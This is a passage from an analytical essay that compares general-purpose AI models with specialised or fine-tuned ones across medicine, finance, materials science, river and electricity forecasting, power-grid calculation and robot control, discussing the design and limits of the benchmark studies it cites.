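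LiveMedBench adds new cases every week, so it can test models on cases from after their training data ended. Of the 38 models, 32 did worse on these cases than on older ones. They may have seen some of the older cases in training, their medical knowledge may have been out of date, or both. Giving the models relevant medical documents raised Qwen3-14B's score on cases from January 2026 from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2's only from 36.8% to 37.2%. This suggests that retrieval can supply some of what a smaller model lacks, as did the earlier *MedMeta* result, in which source material removed MedGemma's advantage over Gemma.

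### Investors' judgement

The clearest win for fine-tuning comes from finance. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026) describes a project by the hedge fund Bridgewater to train a model to sort news and other documents the way its investors do, using a training service from the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. In one of six tasks, the model had to decide whether an article would matter to someone investing in US markets. An investor would dismiss one article about President Trump's claim to Greenland but take a threat of new tariffs on China seriously, even though both concern politics and trade.

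Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini agreed with the investors only about half the time when their instructions only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and redesigned some of the tasks. For example, they asked the models to separate relevant but uninteresting articles from interesting ones, since a small company's stock market debut is financial news but rarely matters to a fund that bets on whole economies. These changes raised accuracy to around 75%. Using software to search for better instructions did not raise it further.

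Fine-tuning needed examples that Bridgewater's experts agreed with, and their time was expensive. The company therefore used a shortcut:

1. It bought labels from vendors whose staff were not financial experts. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong.
2. It trained a model on those labels and had the model label the same documents again.
3. Where the model disagreed with the original label, an expert decided. These documents were either difficult or mislabelled.
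4. It used the corrected labels to fine-tune Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tested the result on separate documents.

The fine-tuned model reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the best general-purpose model, making about 30% fewer mistakes. It also cost 13.8 times less to run. If general-purpose models keep getting cheaper by 13-fold a year, the average rate Roodman and Bye found, their price could fall that far in about a year, but a lower price wouldn't give them the investors' judgement.

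The fine-tuned model's accuracy depended heavily on how it was trained. Training on one task at a time in rotation improved accuracy by 12.1% over mixing the tasks within each small batch. A different way of calculating weight updates improved it by 10.1% over the standard method. Since the final lead was only 6.5 percentage points, the fine-tuned model would probably have lost without either of these choices. A firm with good data but less skill in training might therefore do worse with fine-tuning than with a well-instructed general-purpose model.

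As The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out, the companies evaluated their own work and both benefit from the result. Thinking Machines sells the training service, and Bridgewater sells investment skill. The test also compared a fine-tuned open model with general-purpose models that were given only instructions. It shows that training on thousands of expert decisions can teach a model something that experts struggle to put into words, but not that Qwen was a better starting point than GPT or Claude would have been with the same training.

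The fine-tuned model is built on Qwen, a shared base, which fits the earlier argument about private data. The Decoder adds that a firm that gives its private data to a frontier laboratory may later have to compete with a product built on that data. Fine-tuning an open-weight model avoids this risk.

### Research questions in science

Fine-tuning can help even when it draws on published papers rather than private judgement. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example from materials science. They wrote 330 multiple-choice problems based on recent or otherwise relevant research, including some unpublished work. In a typical problem, the model reads a description of a study and predicts the result, such as the strength of a composite given the way its fibres are woven.

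GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, the best result for a general-purpose model. Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller open-weight model, on a large body of text, including about two million materials papers. About a fifth of the text was general, to help the model keep its other abilities. A second round of training used 133,000 examples of questions and instructions, 23,000 of them about materials. The model's score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, which is level with GPT-6 Astra because the 1.7-point difference is well within the margin of error.

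The specialised model's average on six general tests rose from 79.0% to 79.8%, though its score on one of them fell by 2.3 points. The specialised training therefore did little to narrow the model's abilities, at least on these tests.

The test may have favoured the adapted model in two ways. Its training papers covered composites and two-dimensional materials, and composites are over-represented in the problems. The models also had no search or other tools, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't look up the papers that the adapted model had learned from. A general-purpose model with access to a good library might do better.

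The scoring rule may have mattered too. Most problems had more than one correct option, and a model got nothing if it chose a wrong option but half marks if it left out a correct one. GPT-6 Astra chose all the correct options plus at least one wrong one on 19% of these problems, and the adapted model did so on 5%, so part of its gain could come from learning to be cautious. Chen and colleagues also tested the adapted model on two public sets of materials questions, where it gained 8.6 and 14.0 points, so it had probably learned some materials science as well. Some of the researchers work for a materials technology company, Shanghai Mataria, which could benefit from showing that specialised models work.

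A broader test of laboratory science had the opposite result. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models 1,116 questions about experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science. Many questions involved interpreting images, such as microscope pictures or the bands on a gel that separates proteins. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for the four science models. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model 29.0%.

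All four science models came from one family, called Intern, so the result is weak evidence about specialised models in general. Han and colleagues didn't compare the science models with the base models they were built on. They also work for Alibaba, which makes some of the general-purpose models in the test. But the size of the gap suggests that a model labelled a "science model" won't necessarily outperform a frontier model on scientific questions.

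The two science tests are compatible because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues trained a model for a fairly narrow field and tested it there, while Han and colleagues tested existing models on questions from 17 subfields. Specialised training seems more likely to help when the developer knows what people will ask.

### Public knowledge and private judgement

Across these tests, general-purpose models usually do best when the answers rest on public knowledge. Specialised training on such knowledge can help a small model match a frontier model, as in materials science, but the main benefit is then a lower running cost. Fine-tuned models are more likely to beat general-purpose ones on accuracy when the right answer depends on judgement that an organisation has never written down.

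OpenEvidence doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Much of the medical literature is public, yet physicians in the larger study preferred its answers. The company may have a better idea of which sources doctors trust and how they like an answer laid out, from serving them every day. That knowledge would be private, but it concerns presentation rather than medicine, so a general-purpose model might catch up with better instructions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to tailor the instructions they gave the general-purpose models.

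Specialised models have often quickly lost leads that were based on public knowledge. GPT-4, for example, outperformed BloombergGPT on financial tasks. In medicine, *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain* cites Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted for medicine, as an example of the benefits of training on biomedical text. But *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes how Medprompt, a set of prompting techniques, let a general-purpose model match or beat medically fine-tuned models on standard tests. Medprompt picked relevant worked examples for each question, had the model write out its reasoning, and combined the model's answers across different orderings of the options.

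Specialised medical systems also did well in two tests from 2025. In *GastroGPT*, experts rated a model customised for digestive diseases 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for general-purpose models. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot came top, closely followed by ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The general-purpose models in these tests are now several generations old, so the results are of little use to a hospital choosing a system today.

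Even the June 2026 studies are out of date in this sense, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. A peer reviewer of Vishwanath and colleagues' paper also said that such tests partly measure how new a model is. Developers of general-purpose models update them more often, and a newer model's training data is more likely to include a public test.

New versions of general-purpose models may help less on tasks where they lack a firm's private judgement. Bridgewater found that GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 on its tasks, though it cost 43% more. A future model could get better at inferring a fund's preferences from a few examples, so a specialised system's lead needs retesting even on these tasks.

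### Farm advice

Farm advice draws on both kinds of knowledge. Crop manuals are often public, but a good adviser also knows which seed varieties grow well in the district, which products the nearest shop sells, and which advice local farmers can afford to follow.

An overall score can hide this difference. In a hypothetical example, a general-purpose model gives good answers to 92% of textbook questions and 50% of local ones, while a fine-tuned model does so for 84% and 80%.

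| Share of local questions | General-purpose model, % good answers | Fine-tuned model, % good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.8 | 83.6 |
| 21% | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| 40% | 75.2 | 82.4 |

The general-purpose model wins only if fewer than about a fifth of the questions are local, so a developer could produce either result by choosing the questions. Questions from a service's own users are realistic, but they may leave out questions from farmers who gave up on the service because it couldn't answer them. The same problem may have affected both medical studies.

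A fair test would draw questions from several services and report results for textbook and local questions separately. Agronomists who know the district would grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The test would also compare the fine-tuned model with its own base model and give every system the same local documents. If those documents raised the general-purpose model's score on local questions from 50% to 80%, the advice service would need good records more than its own fine-tuned model.

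Such a test should count dangerous mistakes separately from the average score. If two systems gave good answers to 83% of questions, but one sometimes recommended ten times the safe dose of a pesticide, farmers would be much better off with the other.

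## Head-to-head tests on measurements: rivers, reservoirs and power grids

Anyone can check a river or electricity forecast against gauge or meter readings a day or a month later. This avoids the disagreement over grading that made the two medical studies so hard to compare. These tests are weak in a different way, because the competing models often received different inputs.

### The task and the ways to score it

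A forecasting model takes past readings, usually with weather data, and calculates future values, such as a river's flow tomorrow or a region's electricity use (called load) for each hour of the next day. There are four degrees of generality:

- A single-site model learns from the records of one river gauge or wind farm.
- A domain model learns from many sites of one kind, such as thousands of rivers.
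- A time-series foundation model, such as Chronos, learns from many kinds of series.
- A general language model learns mainly from text, and needs the measurements written out as text or converted by an adapter.

Researchers score forecasts in several ways. Suppose a river's flow is 10, 20 and 60 units on three days, and a model forecasts 12, 18 and 40.

| Measure | Calculation | Score in the example |
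|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average size of the errors | 8 |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Square root of the average squared error, so large errors count more | 11.7 |
| Normalised MAE | MAE as a share of the highest actual value | 13.3% |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | Average error as a share of the actual value at that moment | 21.1% |
| Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) | 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to those of a forecast that always gives the average flow | 0.71 |

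Lower is better for the first four measures. For NSE, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always forecasting the average. The example forecast scores a fairly good 0.71 even though it missed a third of the flood.

### One river or thousands

Hydrologists traditionally fitted a separate model to each basin, the area of land that drains to one point on a river. With neural networks, they get better results by training one model on many basins. One river's record may contain only a few large floods, so training on thousands of records gives the network many more examples, from deserts, mountains and rainforests. The network also receives facts about each basin, such as its elevation, so it can learn both what rivers have in common and how they differ.

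Ryd and Nearing (2025), in *Fine Flood Forecasts*, measured the benefit of fine-tuning a river-flow model on individual basins. The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose internal memory can represent water stored in soil or a reservoir. It used a year of weather to calculate the next day's flow. Ryd and Nearing trained it on 6,375 basins around the world, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each of 159 of those basins.

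| Training data | Median NSE | Mean NSE |
|---|---|---|
| One basin | 0.541 | 0.358 |
| 6,375 basins | 0.583 | 0.473 |
| 6,375 basins, then fine-tuning on one | 0.625 | 0.541 |

Training on many basins and then fine-tuning on each one added 0.042 to the median. Basins where the shared model did badly tended to gain most from fine-tuning, though this trend explained only 11% of the variation. Fine-tuning made forecasts worse in 22% of model-basin combinations, so a flood agency would need to hold back some records to check the result.

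The shared model, which only river forecasters share, has just 260,000 weights and took 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. Agencies therefore have little reason to share it to save computing. They have more reason to share it for its data, because no single country has records from so many kinds of river. Many agencies also have records they don't want to publish, and Ryd and Nearing point out that an agency can download the shared model and fine-tune it privately.

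### Chronos in a wetland and on rivers

Two studies from 2025 tested whether a time-series foundation model could replace models trained on water data, and reached opposite conclusions. In *How Effective are Large Time Series Models in Hydrology*, Rangaraj, Shi and colleagues (2025) forecast water levels at five stations in the Florida Everglades. They trained 12 task-specific models on 989 days of local data and ran five foundation models without training them on that data. For forecasts 28 days ahead, the foundation model Chronos had a mean absolute error of 0.088, half that of the best task-specific model (0.176).

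Chronos also did best on unusually high and low water levels. It identified 71% of these extremes 28 days ahead, compared with 31% for the model that came second on average error. But the other four foundation models had average errors of 0.238 to 0.385, all worse than the best task-specific model. A park authority that picked one of the five foundation models without testing it would probably have done better to train its own task-specific model.

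In *Leveraging Exogenous Signals for Hydrology Time Series Forecasting*, the domain model, an LSTM trained on 534 US river basins, predicted river flow more accurately than Chronos and Sundial, both used zero-shot. On 137 other basins, its RMSE was 0.0161, compared with 0.0238 for Chronos and 0.0252 for Sundial. None of the three models had trained on the test basins, so the LSTM's advantage came from training on other rivers.

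Access to rainfall data is an obvious explanation. The LSTM received past rainfall, temperature and facts about each basin, while Chronos and Sundial received only past values of the series they were forecasting. A river can rise within hours of a storm, so the previous day's flow may not indicate that a rise is coming.

Rainfall can't be the whole explanation, because the task-specific models in the Everglades also had rainfall data and lost to Chronos. They may have had too few examples to learn from. The LSTM had 7,031 days of records for each of 534 basins, or about 3.75 million days in total, while the Everglades models had 989 days. Water also moves slowly through the Everglades, so past levels probably predict future levels better there than on a fast river.

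Rangaraj and colleagues suggest that Chronos did well because its training data included daily weather from stations across the United States, which the other four foundation models lacked. The river study casts some doubt on this, because Sundial did slightly worse than Chronos even though more than 62% of Sundial's training data came from climate records.

The river study's design may also have favoured the LSTM. The researchers split the data by place, not by date, so the LSTM trained on the same years it was tested on. It also received each basin's location and the position of each day in the record. In principle, it could have learned that a storm hit a region on a particular date and applied this to a neighbouring test basin.

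### River models with equal inputs

In *EvoBench*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight neural networks the same weather, basin facts and training records. They compared them with the US National Water Model, which calculates flow from physical processes, and with HBV, a much simpler hydrological model. The table gives results for 162 US basins from 2011 to 2022. Flood bias is the average percentage error on days of peak flow.

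| Model | Type | Median NSE | Flood bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Recurrent network | 0.674 | −32% |
| National Water Model | Physical model | 0.644 | −13% |
| HBV | Simple hydrological model | 0.482 | −37% |
| PatchTST | Transformer for any time series | 0.465 | −44% |
| TSMixer | Simple network for any time series | 0.323 | −38% |

Even when given the same rainfall, two architectures designed for any time series did worse than the simple hydrological model. Each network went through the training data only once, with little tuning, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. The result favours the LSTM architecture for rivers, but because every network started from random weights, it doesn't show how a foundation model pretrained on other series would do with the same rainfall.

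The flood results matter more for public safety than the overall ranking does. The LSTM had the best NSE but underestimated peak flows by about a third, as in the three-day example. In dry basins, it overestimated low flows by 219% and underestimated peaks by about 30%, errors that would partly cancel in an average bias. A flood agency might reasonably prefer the National Water Model, despite its lower overall score.

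A more specialised LSTM did better on rivers without gauges. When the researchers withheld whole groups of similar basins from training, the ordinary LSTM's NSE fell from 0.674 to 0.484. A version designed to make more use of facts about each basin fell only from 0.633 to 0.529. Even within a single domain, the best architecture may therefore depend on whether a river has records.

These models calculated flow from weather that had already happened. A real forecast also depends on predicted rain, which adds error that the scores don't include.

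### Electricity forecasts with and without weather

Energy researchers have tested the same foundation models with and without weather data, a comparison missing from the river studies. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) runs a daily contest for six European electricity zones. At 11:30 each morning, half an hour before the market deadline, every model forecasts the next day's prices, wind power, solar power and load in 15-minute steps. Because the actual values don't exist yet, they can't be in the models' training data.

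Ten foundation models each ran in two versions during the first 32 days, in October and early November 2026. Both versions received the previous 28 days of readings, and one also received weather forecasts and, for prices, expected load and fuel costs. The extra inputs reduced the models' errors by 37% to 51% overall. The table shows the change in error for four of the models.

| Model | Price | Wind | Solar | Load |
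|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | −34% | −67% | −57% | −4% |
| TimesFM 3.0 (Google) | −33% | −73% | −61% | −1% |
| Timestral (Mistral AI) | −21% | −72% | −53% | −3% |
| TimesFM 2.5 (Google) | −15% | −65% | −48% | +31% |

The wind forecasts show most clearly why weather data matters. On 8 October, Belgian wind farms produced more than 3 gigawatts until midday. Without weather data, Chronos-2 continued the recent calm and forecast less than 0.3 gigawatts for the whole day. Adding weather data made little difference to the load results because load mostly follows daily and weekly patterns that past readings already contain. TimesFM 2.5 can't use weather data directly and relied on a separate statistical step, which worked badly for load.

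When given weather data, the foundation models were competitive with models trained for the task. Genov and colleagues divided each model's mean absolute error by the error from repeating last week's values, so lower scores are better. Five foundation models took weather data directly and ran for almost the whole period. Four of them scored 0.282 to 0.320, and the fifth was about level with LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees. LightGBM scored 0.330 to 0.337 after training on 28 days of data.

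A LightGBM model trained on two years of data scored 0.293 over the days it ran, within the foundation models' range of 0.270 to 0.323. A new wind farm with a month of records might therefore do best with a foundation model. An established farm has less reason to switch, but it gains little accuracy from maintaining its own model.

The grid operators' own forecasts were harder to beat. The two best foundation models had 16% and 22% more error on wind and solar power than the operators' forecasts published before the market deadline. On load they had 6% and 4% more, differences small enough to be due to chance. The two-year LightGBM model matched the operators on wind and solar but had 22% more error on load. Long local records may be more useful for wind and solar because output depends on particular turbines, panels and terrain.

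Newer foundation models have narrowed the gap with the operators. On one set of forecasts, TimesFM 2.5, released in September 2025, had 62% more error than the operators. Chronos-2, released a month later, had 20% more, and Timestral, released in October 2026, had 11% more. Only the improvement from TimesFM 2.5 to Chronos-2 was clearly larger than chance could explain, and part of it may be due to TimesFM 2.5's trouble with weather.

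The most accurate entry over 14 days combined both kinds of model, taking the median of forecasts from five foundation models and the two-year LightGBM model. The rankings could differ in another month, especially in winter, when demand is higher and there is less sun.

### Local training data in Texas

Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, were less impressed by zero-shot forecasts. They tested five foundation models on wind, solar and load data from Texas, without weather inputs. Normalised MAE for next-day forecasts ranged from about 8% to 14%, which they considered far too high for running a grid. Fine-tuning on a year of local data reduced it to about 3–5%.

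TimesFM was the most accurate foundation model on the solar task. The LSTM and TimeXer, a transformer, both started from random weights instead of pretrained ones.

| Local training data | TimesFM | TimeXer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.25% | Not possible | Not possible |
| A fifth of the year's data | 8.36% | 14.15% | 27.13% |
| The full year | 3.71% | 3.85% | 6.71% |
| The full year, tested at new sites | 4.73% | 6.81% | 12.35% |

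With a full year of data, pretraining gave TimesFM almost no advantage over TimeXer at the sites they had trained on. It helped much more when data were scarce or the site was new. Za'ter and Hodge's results contradict their claim that foundation models often do better with a fifth of the data than an LSTM does with all of it. On solar power, for example, the LSTM trained on all the data had an error of 6.71%, lower than that of every foundation model trained on a fifth of it.

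The Texas and European results conflict less than they seem to. The Texas study used older models and gave them no weather data in the zero-shot tests. It also gave them at most about two days of past readings, too few to show how a Saturday differs from a Friday, while the European models received four weeks. Zero-shot forecasting may therefore work much better than the Texas figures suggest, but only if the models receive the right inputs.

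### The operator's forecast in California

In *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026), zero-shot Chronos had a MAPE of 7.59% when forecasting California's load 24 hours ahead. The paper compares this with the grid operator's 4.55%, but the comparison isn't fair. The Chronos figure comes from a test on data from November 2023 to November 2025, while the operator's comes from a heat wave in July 2024. A company that sells rival forecasts calculated the operator's figure. Elsewhere, the paper gives a MAPE of 5.23% for the same version of Chronos.

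The comparisons within the study are more useful. Chronos had the lowest error of any model when forecasting one hour ahead, at 2.10%, compared with 4.44% for the best model trained on Californian data. It no longer led at 24 hours. Weather data reduced the error of PowerMamba, a network designed for electricity data, from 7.31% to 3.68%, but Chronos had no weather data. As in the river study, it is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from the model and how much from its inputs.

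Hong and Lee also show why a grid operator shouldn't choose a model by average error alone. Under-forecasting demand can cause blackouts, while over-forecasting mainly wastes money. Two of their models had almost the same average error (MAPE), 3.84% and 3.86%. To cover all but the worst 0.5% of under-forecasts, an operator would need spare capacity equal to 17.5% of the forecast with the first model and 12.8% with the second. Comparisons of general and specialised models rarely report how much spare capacity each model would require.

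### Foundation models for power grids

A power-flow calculation finds the voltage at each point of a grid and the power on each line, given what generators supply and customers use. Optimal power flow also chooses each generator's output so that the grid meets demand at the lowest cost within its limits. Engineers can solve both accurately with standard software, but planning studies may need thousands of solutions. To save time, they can use the "DC approximation", which simplifies the equations.

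Several groups have trained "grid foundation models" to predict the solutions faster. Despite the name, these are domain models, since they learn only from power grids. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three of them on altered lines, heavier loads and unfamiliar grids, all outside their training data. A useful model should at least beat the DC approximation.

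LUMINA's predictions of generator output were five times as accurate as the DC approximation on a grid from its training data. On an unfamiliar grid of similar size and electrical properties, they were 17 times less accurate. GridSFM held up better under heavier loads and on moderately unfamiliar grids, but on the least familiar grid its error was ten times the approximation's. When used zero-shot, GENCO did worse than the approximation on every grid, including one it had trained on.

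After fine-tuning on one grid, GENCO was 7.6 times as accurate as the approximation on that grid. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made 12 of the grid's lines about five times longer, and at ten times the length GENCO's error was more than double the approximation's. Few real lines change that much, but a utility's records can contain errors, and grids gain new lines. Adding one line increased the fine-tuned model's error by up to 20 times, although the model was still more accurate than the approximation.

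These failures are hard to notice because the models always return an answer, whereas standard software reports when it can't find a solution. After one line was added, GridSFM's estimate of generating cost was still only 1.1% off, but nearby generators would have exceeded their limits for reactive power, which supports voltage, by nearly five times their permitted range. Engineers can check a model's answer by using it as a starting point for the standard software, but this gives up some of the time saved.

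The river network and the grid models both learn from many sites, but the river network seems to transfer better. One reason may be that rivers in similar climates respond to rain in similar ways, while a new line can change the flow of power across a whole grid. A grid model that predicts solutions from past examples is not guaranteed to satisfy the equations for a new grid.

### How general the successful models are

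For rivers, the evidence suggests that designs are converging on specialised hydrology models. A single network can model thousands of basins, with local fine-tuning where it helps. Time-series foundation models have one striking win, in a slow-moving wetland, but none of the studies compared a foundation model that uses rainfall data with a good river LSTM. Chronos-2 can take weather inputs, so researchers could now run that test.

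Electricity forecasting has moved further towards shared models. A time-series foundation model with weather inputs can now roughly match a model trained on two years of local data, so one set of weights could forecast wind in Denmark and prices in France. In power flow, it looks too early to converge even on a shared domain-specific model.

Cost is unlikely to stop the spread of time-series foundation models. Genov and colleagues ran all of their roughly 40 forecasters for all six zones in 17 minutes on a small server with no more memory than an ordinary laptop. With running costs this low, a specialised model can hardly pay for itself by being cheaper to run, as it could in the earlier break-even example. It must be more accurate by enough to justify the staff time spent maintaining it.

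None of this means that general-purpose models are absorbing these tasks. Like AlphaFold 3, a time-series foundation model is broad only within its own domain. It handles many series but can't answer a customer's question. If utilities adopt such models, neighbouring utilities may end up with the same forecaster, but at each utility the forecaster will still be a different technology from the help line.

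Of these studies, only the Everglades test included a forecaster built on a language model, TimeLLM. It uses an adapter to convert measurements into a form that an unmodified language model can process. Its MAE at 28 days was 0.242, compared with 0.176 for the best task-specific model and 0.088 for Chronos, and it identified almost none of the extreme water levels. Its language model is now old, and the adapter had only 989 days of training data, so the result is weak evidence of what a frontier model could do.

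A frontier model could also run Chronos as a tool, but Chronos would still make the forecast. *EvoBench* already uses a language model in a supporting role, to judge whether a bad score comes from a weak river model or a faulty gauge. To test for absorption, researchers would have to give a frontier model the readings and the weather but no forecasting tool, and compare its forecasts with those of Chronos-2 and a local model on the same days.

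## Tests on robots, and the case of eldercare

Forecasting still lacks a direct test of frontier models working without specialised tools, but robotics now has several. Researchers have given language models camera images and let them control a robot's arms. Others have trained one model for many robots and compared it with models trained for a single robot. Robots are a hard case for general-purpose models because the web holds trillions of words but few recordings of robots at work, and because robots of different designs move differently.

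### What a robot policy has to learn

A robot policy is a model that turns what a robot senses into movements. One kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces a short series of movements. According to Physics World, developers typically start from an existing model of images and text, then fine-tune it on robot tasks. Many VLAs therefore have a shared base, even those that a company trains for a single machine.

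The same command can have different effects on different robots. One robot may have a single arm with six joints and a gripper, while another has two arms, two hands, a waist and a neck, with 31 joints in all. If the seventh number in a command bends one robot's elbow and turns another's head, training a model on both is likely to cause negative transfer. Robots also differ in where their cameras sit and how many commands they need each second.

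*Being-H0.5* (2026), which describes a VLA from a group called BeingBeyond, deals with this by giving each kind of joint a fixed place in a shared list of 200 places. The 31-joint robot fills 31, a single arm with a jointed hand fills 13, and unused places stay at zero. An elbow is then always in the same place, though a heavy elbow still behaves differently from a light one.

### One walking controller for many humanoids

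Walking needs a simpler policy, with no camera input. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one whose inputs are joint and balance readings plus commands for speed and posture. They generated random humanoid bodies in simulation instead of collecting data from real robots. They varied limb weights and joint positions, and locked some joints so that between 12 and 32 could move. They then tested the policy on 12 simulated humanoids left out of training, and compared it with 12 specialists, each trained on one of those robots.

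| Average error in following commands | Specialists | General controller |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed (metres per second) | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| Sideways speed (metres per second) | 0.079 | 0.116 |
| Turning speed (radians per second) | 0.121 | 0.160 |
| Pelvis angle (radians) | 0.138 | 0.097 |

Every robot stayed upright under both kinds of controller. The general controller earned about 85% of the specialists' return (the total reward that training is meant to maximise). After fine-tuning on each robot, it earned about 10% more than the specialists, and it reached that level faster than a controller trained from scratch. Ryd and Nearing found much the same with rivers, where broad training followed by local fine-tuning beat either one alone. However, Xue and colleagues could generate as many robot bodies as their computing power allowed, while the supply of rivers with real flow records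 is limited.

The general controller also made seven real humanoid robots walk without further training. When told to walk at 0.6 metres per second, they missed that speed by 0.062 to 0.131 metres per second, and these errors were 27% to 108% larger than in simulation. The controller is general only in that it can move different bodies, so a person or another model has to set where the robot goes.

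### Pooling data from robots that handle objects

*Being-H0.5* learned from about 35,000 hours of data, including 16,000 hours of video of people using their hands and 14,000 hours from robots of 30 designs. Its developers made specialists by fine-tuning separate copies, and a generalist by fine-tuning one copy on everything together. On LIBERO, a set of simulated arm tasks, the specialists succeeded in 98.9% of attempts and the generalist in 97.6%. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the specialists succeeded in 53.9% and the generalist in 53.3%.

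The specialists also led in most categories of task on five real robots, usually by a small margin. The scorers did not know which policy was running, a precaution many robot tests omit. When the developers skipped the broad pretraining, the specialists still learned their tasks reasonably well, but the generalist got substantially worse and fell behind them. Broad pretraining therefore mattered more to the generalist, which had to control several robot bodies.

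In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) started from the same base model but found a larger loss from pooling. They fine-tuned the model for three real robots and two simulators, and ran 12 real tasks 20 times each.

| Weight given to the training examples | Success, separate policies | Success, one pooled policy | Loss from pooling |
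|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 60.8% | 50.0% | 10.8 points |
| Higher for clear examples | 67.1% | 63.8% | 3.3 points |

The second row uses a method that judges how clearly each recorded movement led to what happened next. A small network receives a description of the movement and predicts which outcome followed it, choosing from a set that contains the real outcome and outcomes from other recordings. If the network is confident in its choice, the recording counts for up to four times the normal weight in training. A recording of a hesitant or confusing movement can count for as little as a quarter of the normal weight.

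With equal weights, the pooled policy did worse on all 12 tasks and succeeded 26 fewer times in 240 trials. With the new weights, the difference was only eight trials, which could easily be chance. Part of the original loss may also reflect less practice rather than conflicts between robot bodies, since each run lasted 60,000 steps and the pooled policy therefore practised less on each robot than a specialist did. The *Being-H0.5* generalist, by contrast, trained for about twice as many steps as each specialist because it had two simulated benchmarks to learn.

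The two teams overlap, so their results don't confirm each other independently. All of their main specialists were also developed from one broadly trained model. The comparison is therefore between two ways of further training that model, and it doesn't show whether a robot maker should do without such a model.

### Training on many tasks at once

Improving one generalist can take less training than improving many specialists. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues had π0.5, a vision-language-action model, practise picking up household objects in simulation and learn from its successes and failures. One run over 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer training steps than 16 single-task runs to reach a similar improvement. The single-task models remained slightly better at their own tasks.

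The experts did worse on objects they had not practised with, often worse than before the extra training. Practice on up to 144 tasks, using the better learning methods, raised success on unfamiliar objects by as much as 39 percentage points. That seems more useful in a home than a narrow lead at lifting one type of box. But the gains were uneven. After 144 tasks, the strongest method overall lifted unfamiliar wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below the rate before the extra practice. On LIBERO, whose tasks differ more from one another, the extra practice did not carry over to new tasks at all.

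### Language models as robot controllers

None of these policies can draft a letter or answer a medical question. Absorption would be stronger if a frontier model controlled the robot itself.

In July 2026, language models mostly failed to control robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported that models directing a simulated arm completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, and that none could get a fallen humanoid to its feet. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds. They did much better when they gave high-level commands to a pretrained controller. However, a language model supervising a vision-language-action model (VLA) did somewhat worse overall than the VLA alone, although the strongest language models helped with tasks the VLA could not do by itself.

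OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, made direct control of robot arms far more successful. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a success rate of 57.1% on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, or 69.2% with ten times the budget. The best specialised robot model in the comparison scored 42.9%. Nvidia later got 74.8% from Astra on the same benchmark without fine-tuning it on robot data, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). By then the best specialised score on the leaderboard was 51.0%. OpenAI has since closed its separate robotics team and moved the staff into its general-model and applied groups.

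This is stronger evidence for absorption than anything in the forecasting tests, but the version that succeeded 74.8% of the time cost about $36 per successful task. A simpler version succeeded 66.3% of the time for about $2, but took more than 18 seconds over each decision, while specialised policies need only milliseconds. An 18-second delay is workable when the task is to move a simulated cup, but too long when a person is losing their balance.

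The mix of tasks in a benchmark also affects which model wins. Astra briefly led RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, and Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined how. Astra did very well on tasks that needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that needed precision, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths. A few more precision tasks might have put one of them first, just as the share of local questions decided the winner in the farm-advice example.

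Combining a general-purpose model with a robot-specific one can save money. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team ran Astra on 50 RoboDojo attempts with help from π0.5 and 50 without. With the help, Astra processed about 45% less text and image data. *VICTR* (2026) tried Astra on a two-armed robot and found that it planned well, but that robot-specific policies were still better at carrying out the movements.

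In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, moved on to a whole humanoid. It gave nine language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 for ten household and industrial tasks, with five practice runs at each. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the language models handled only part of the robot's control.

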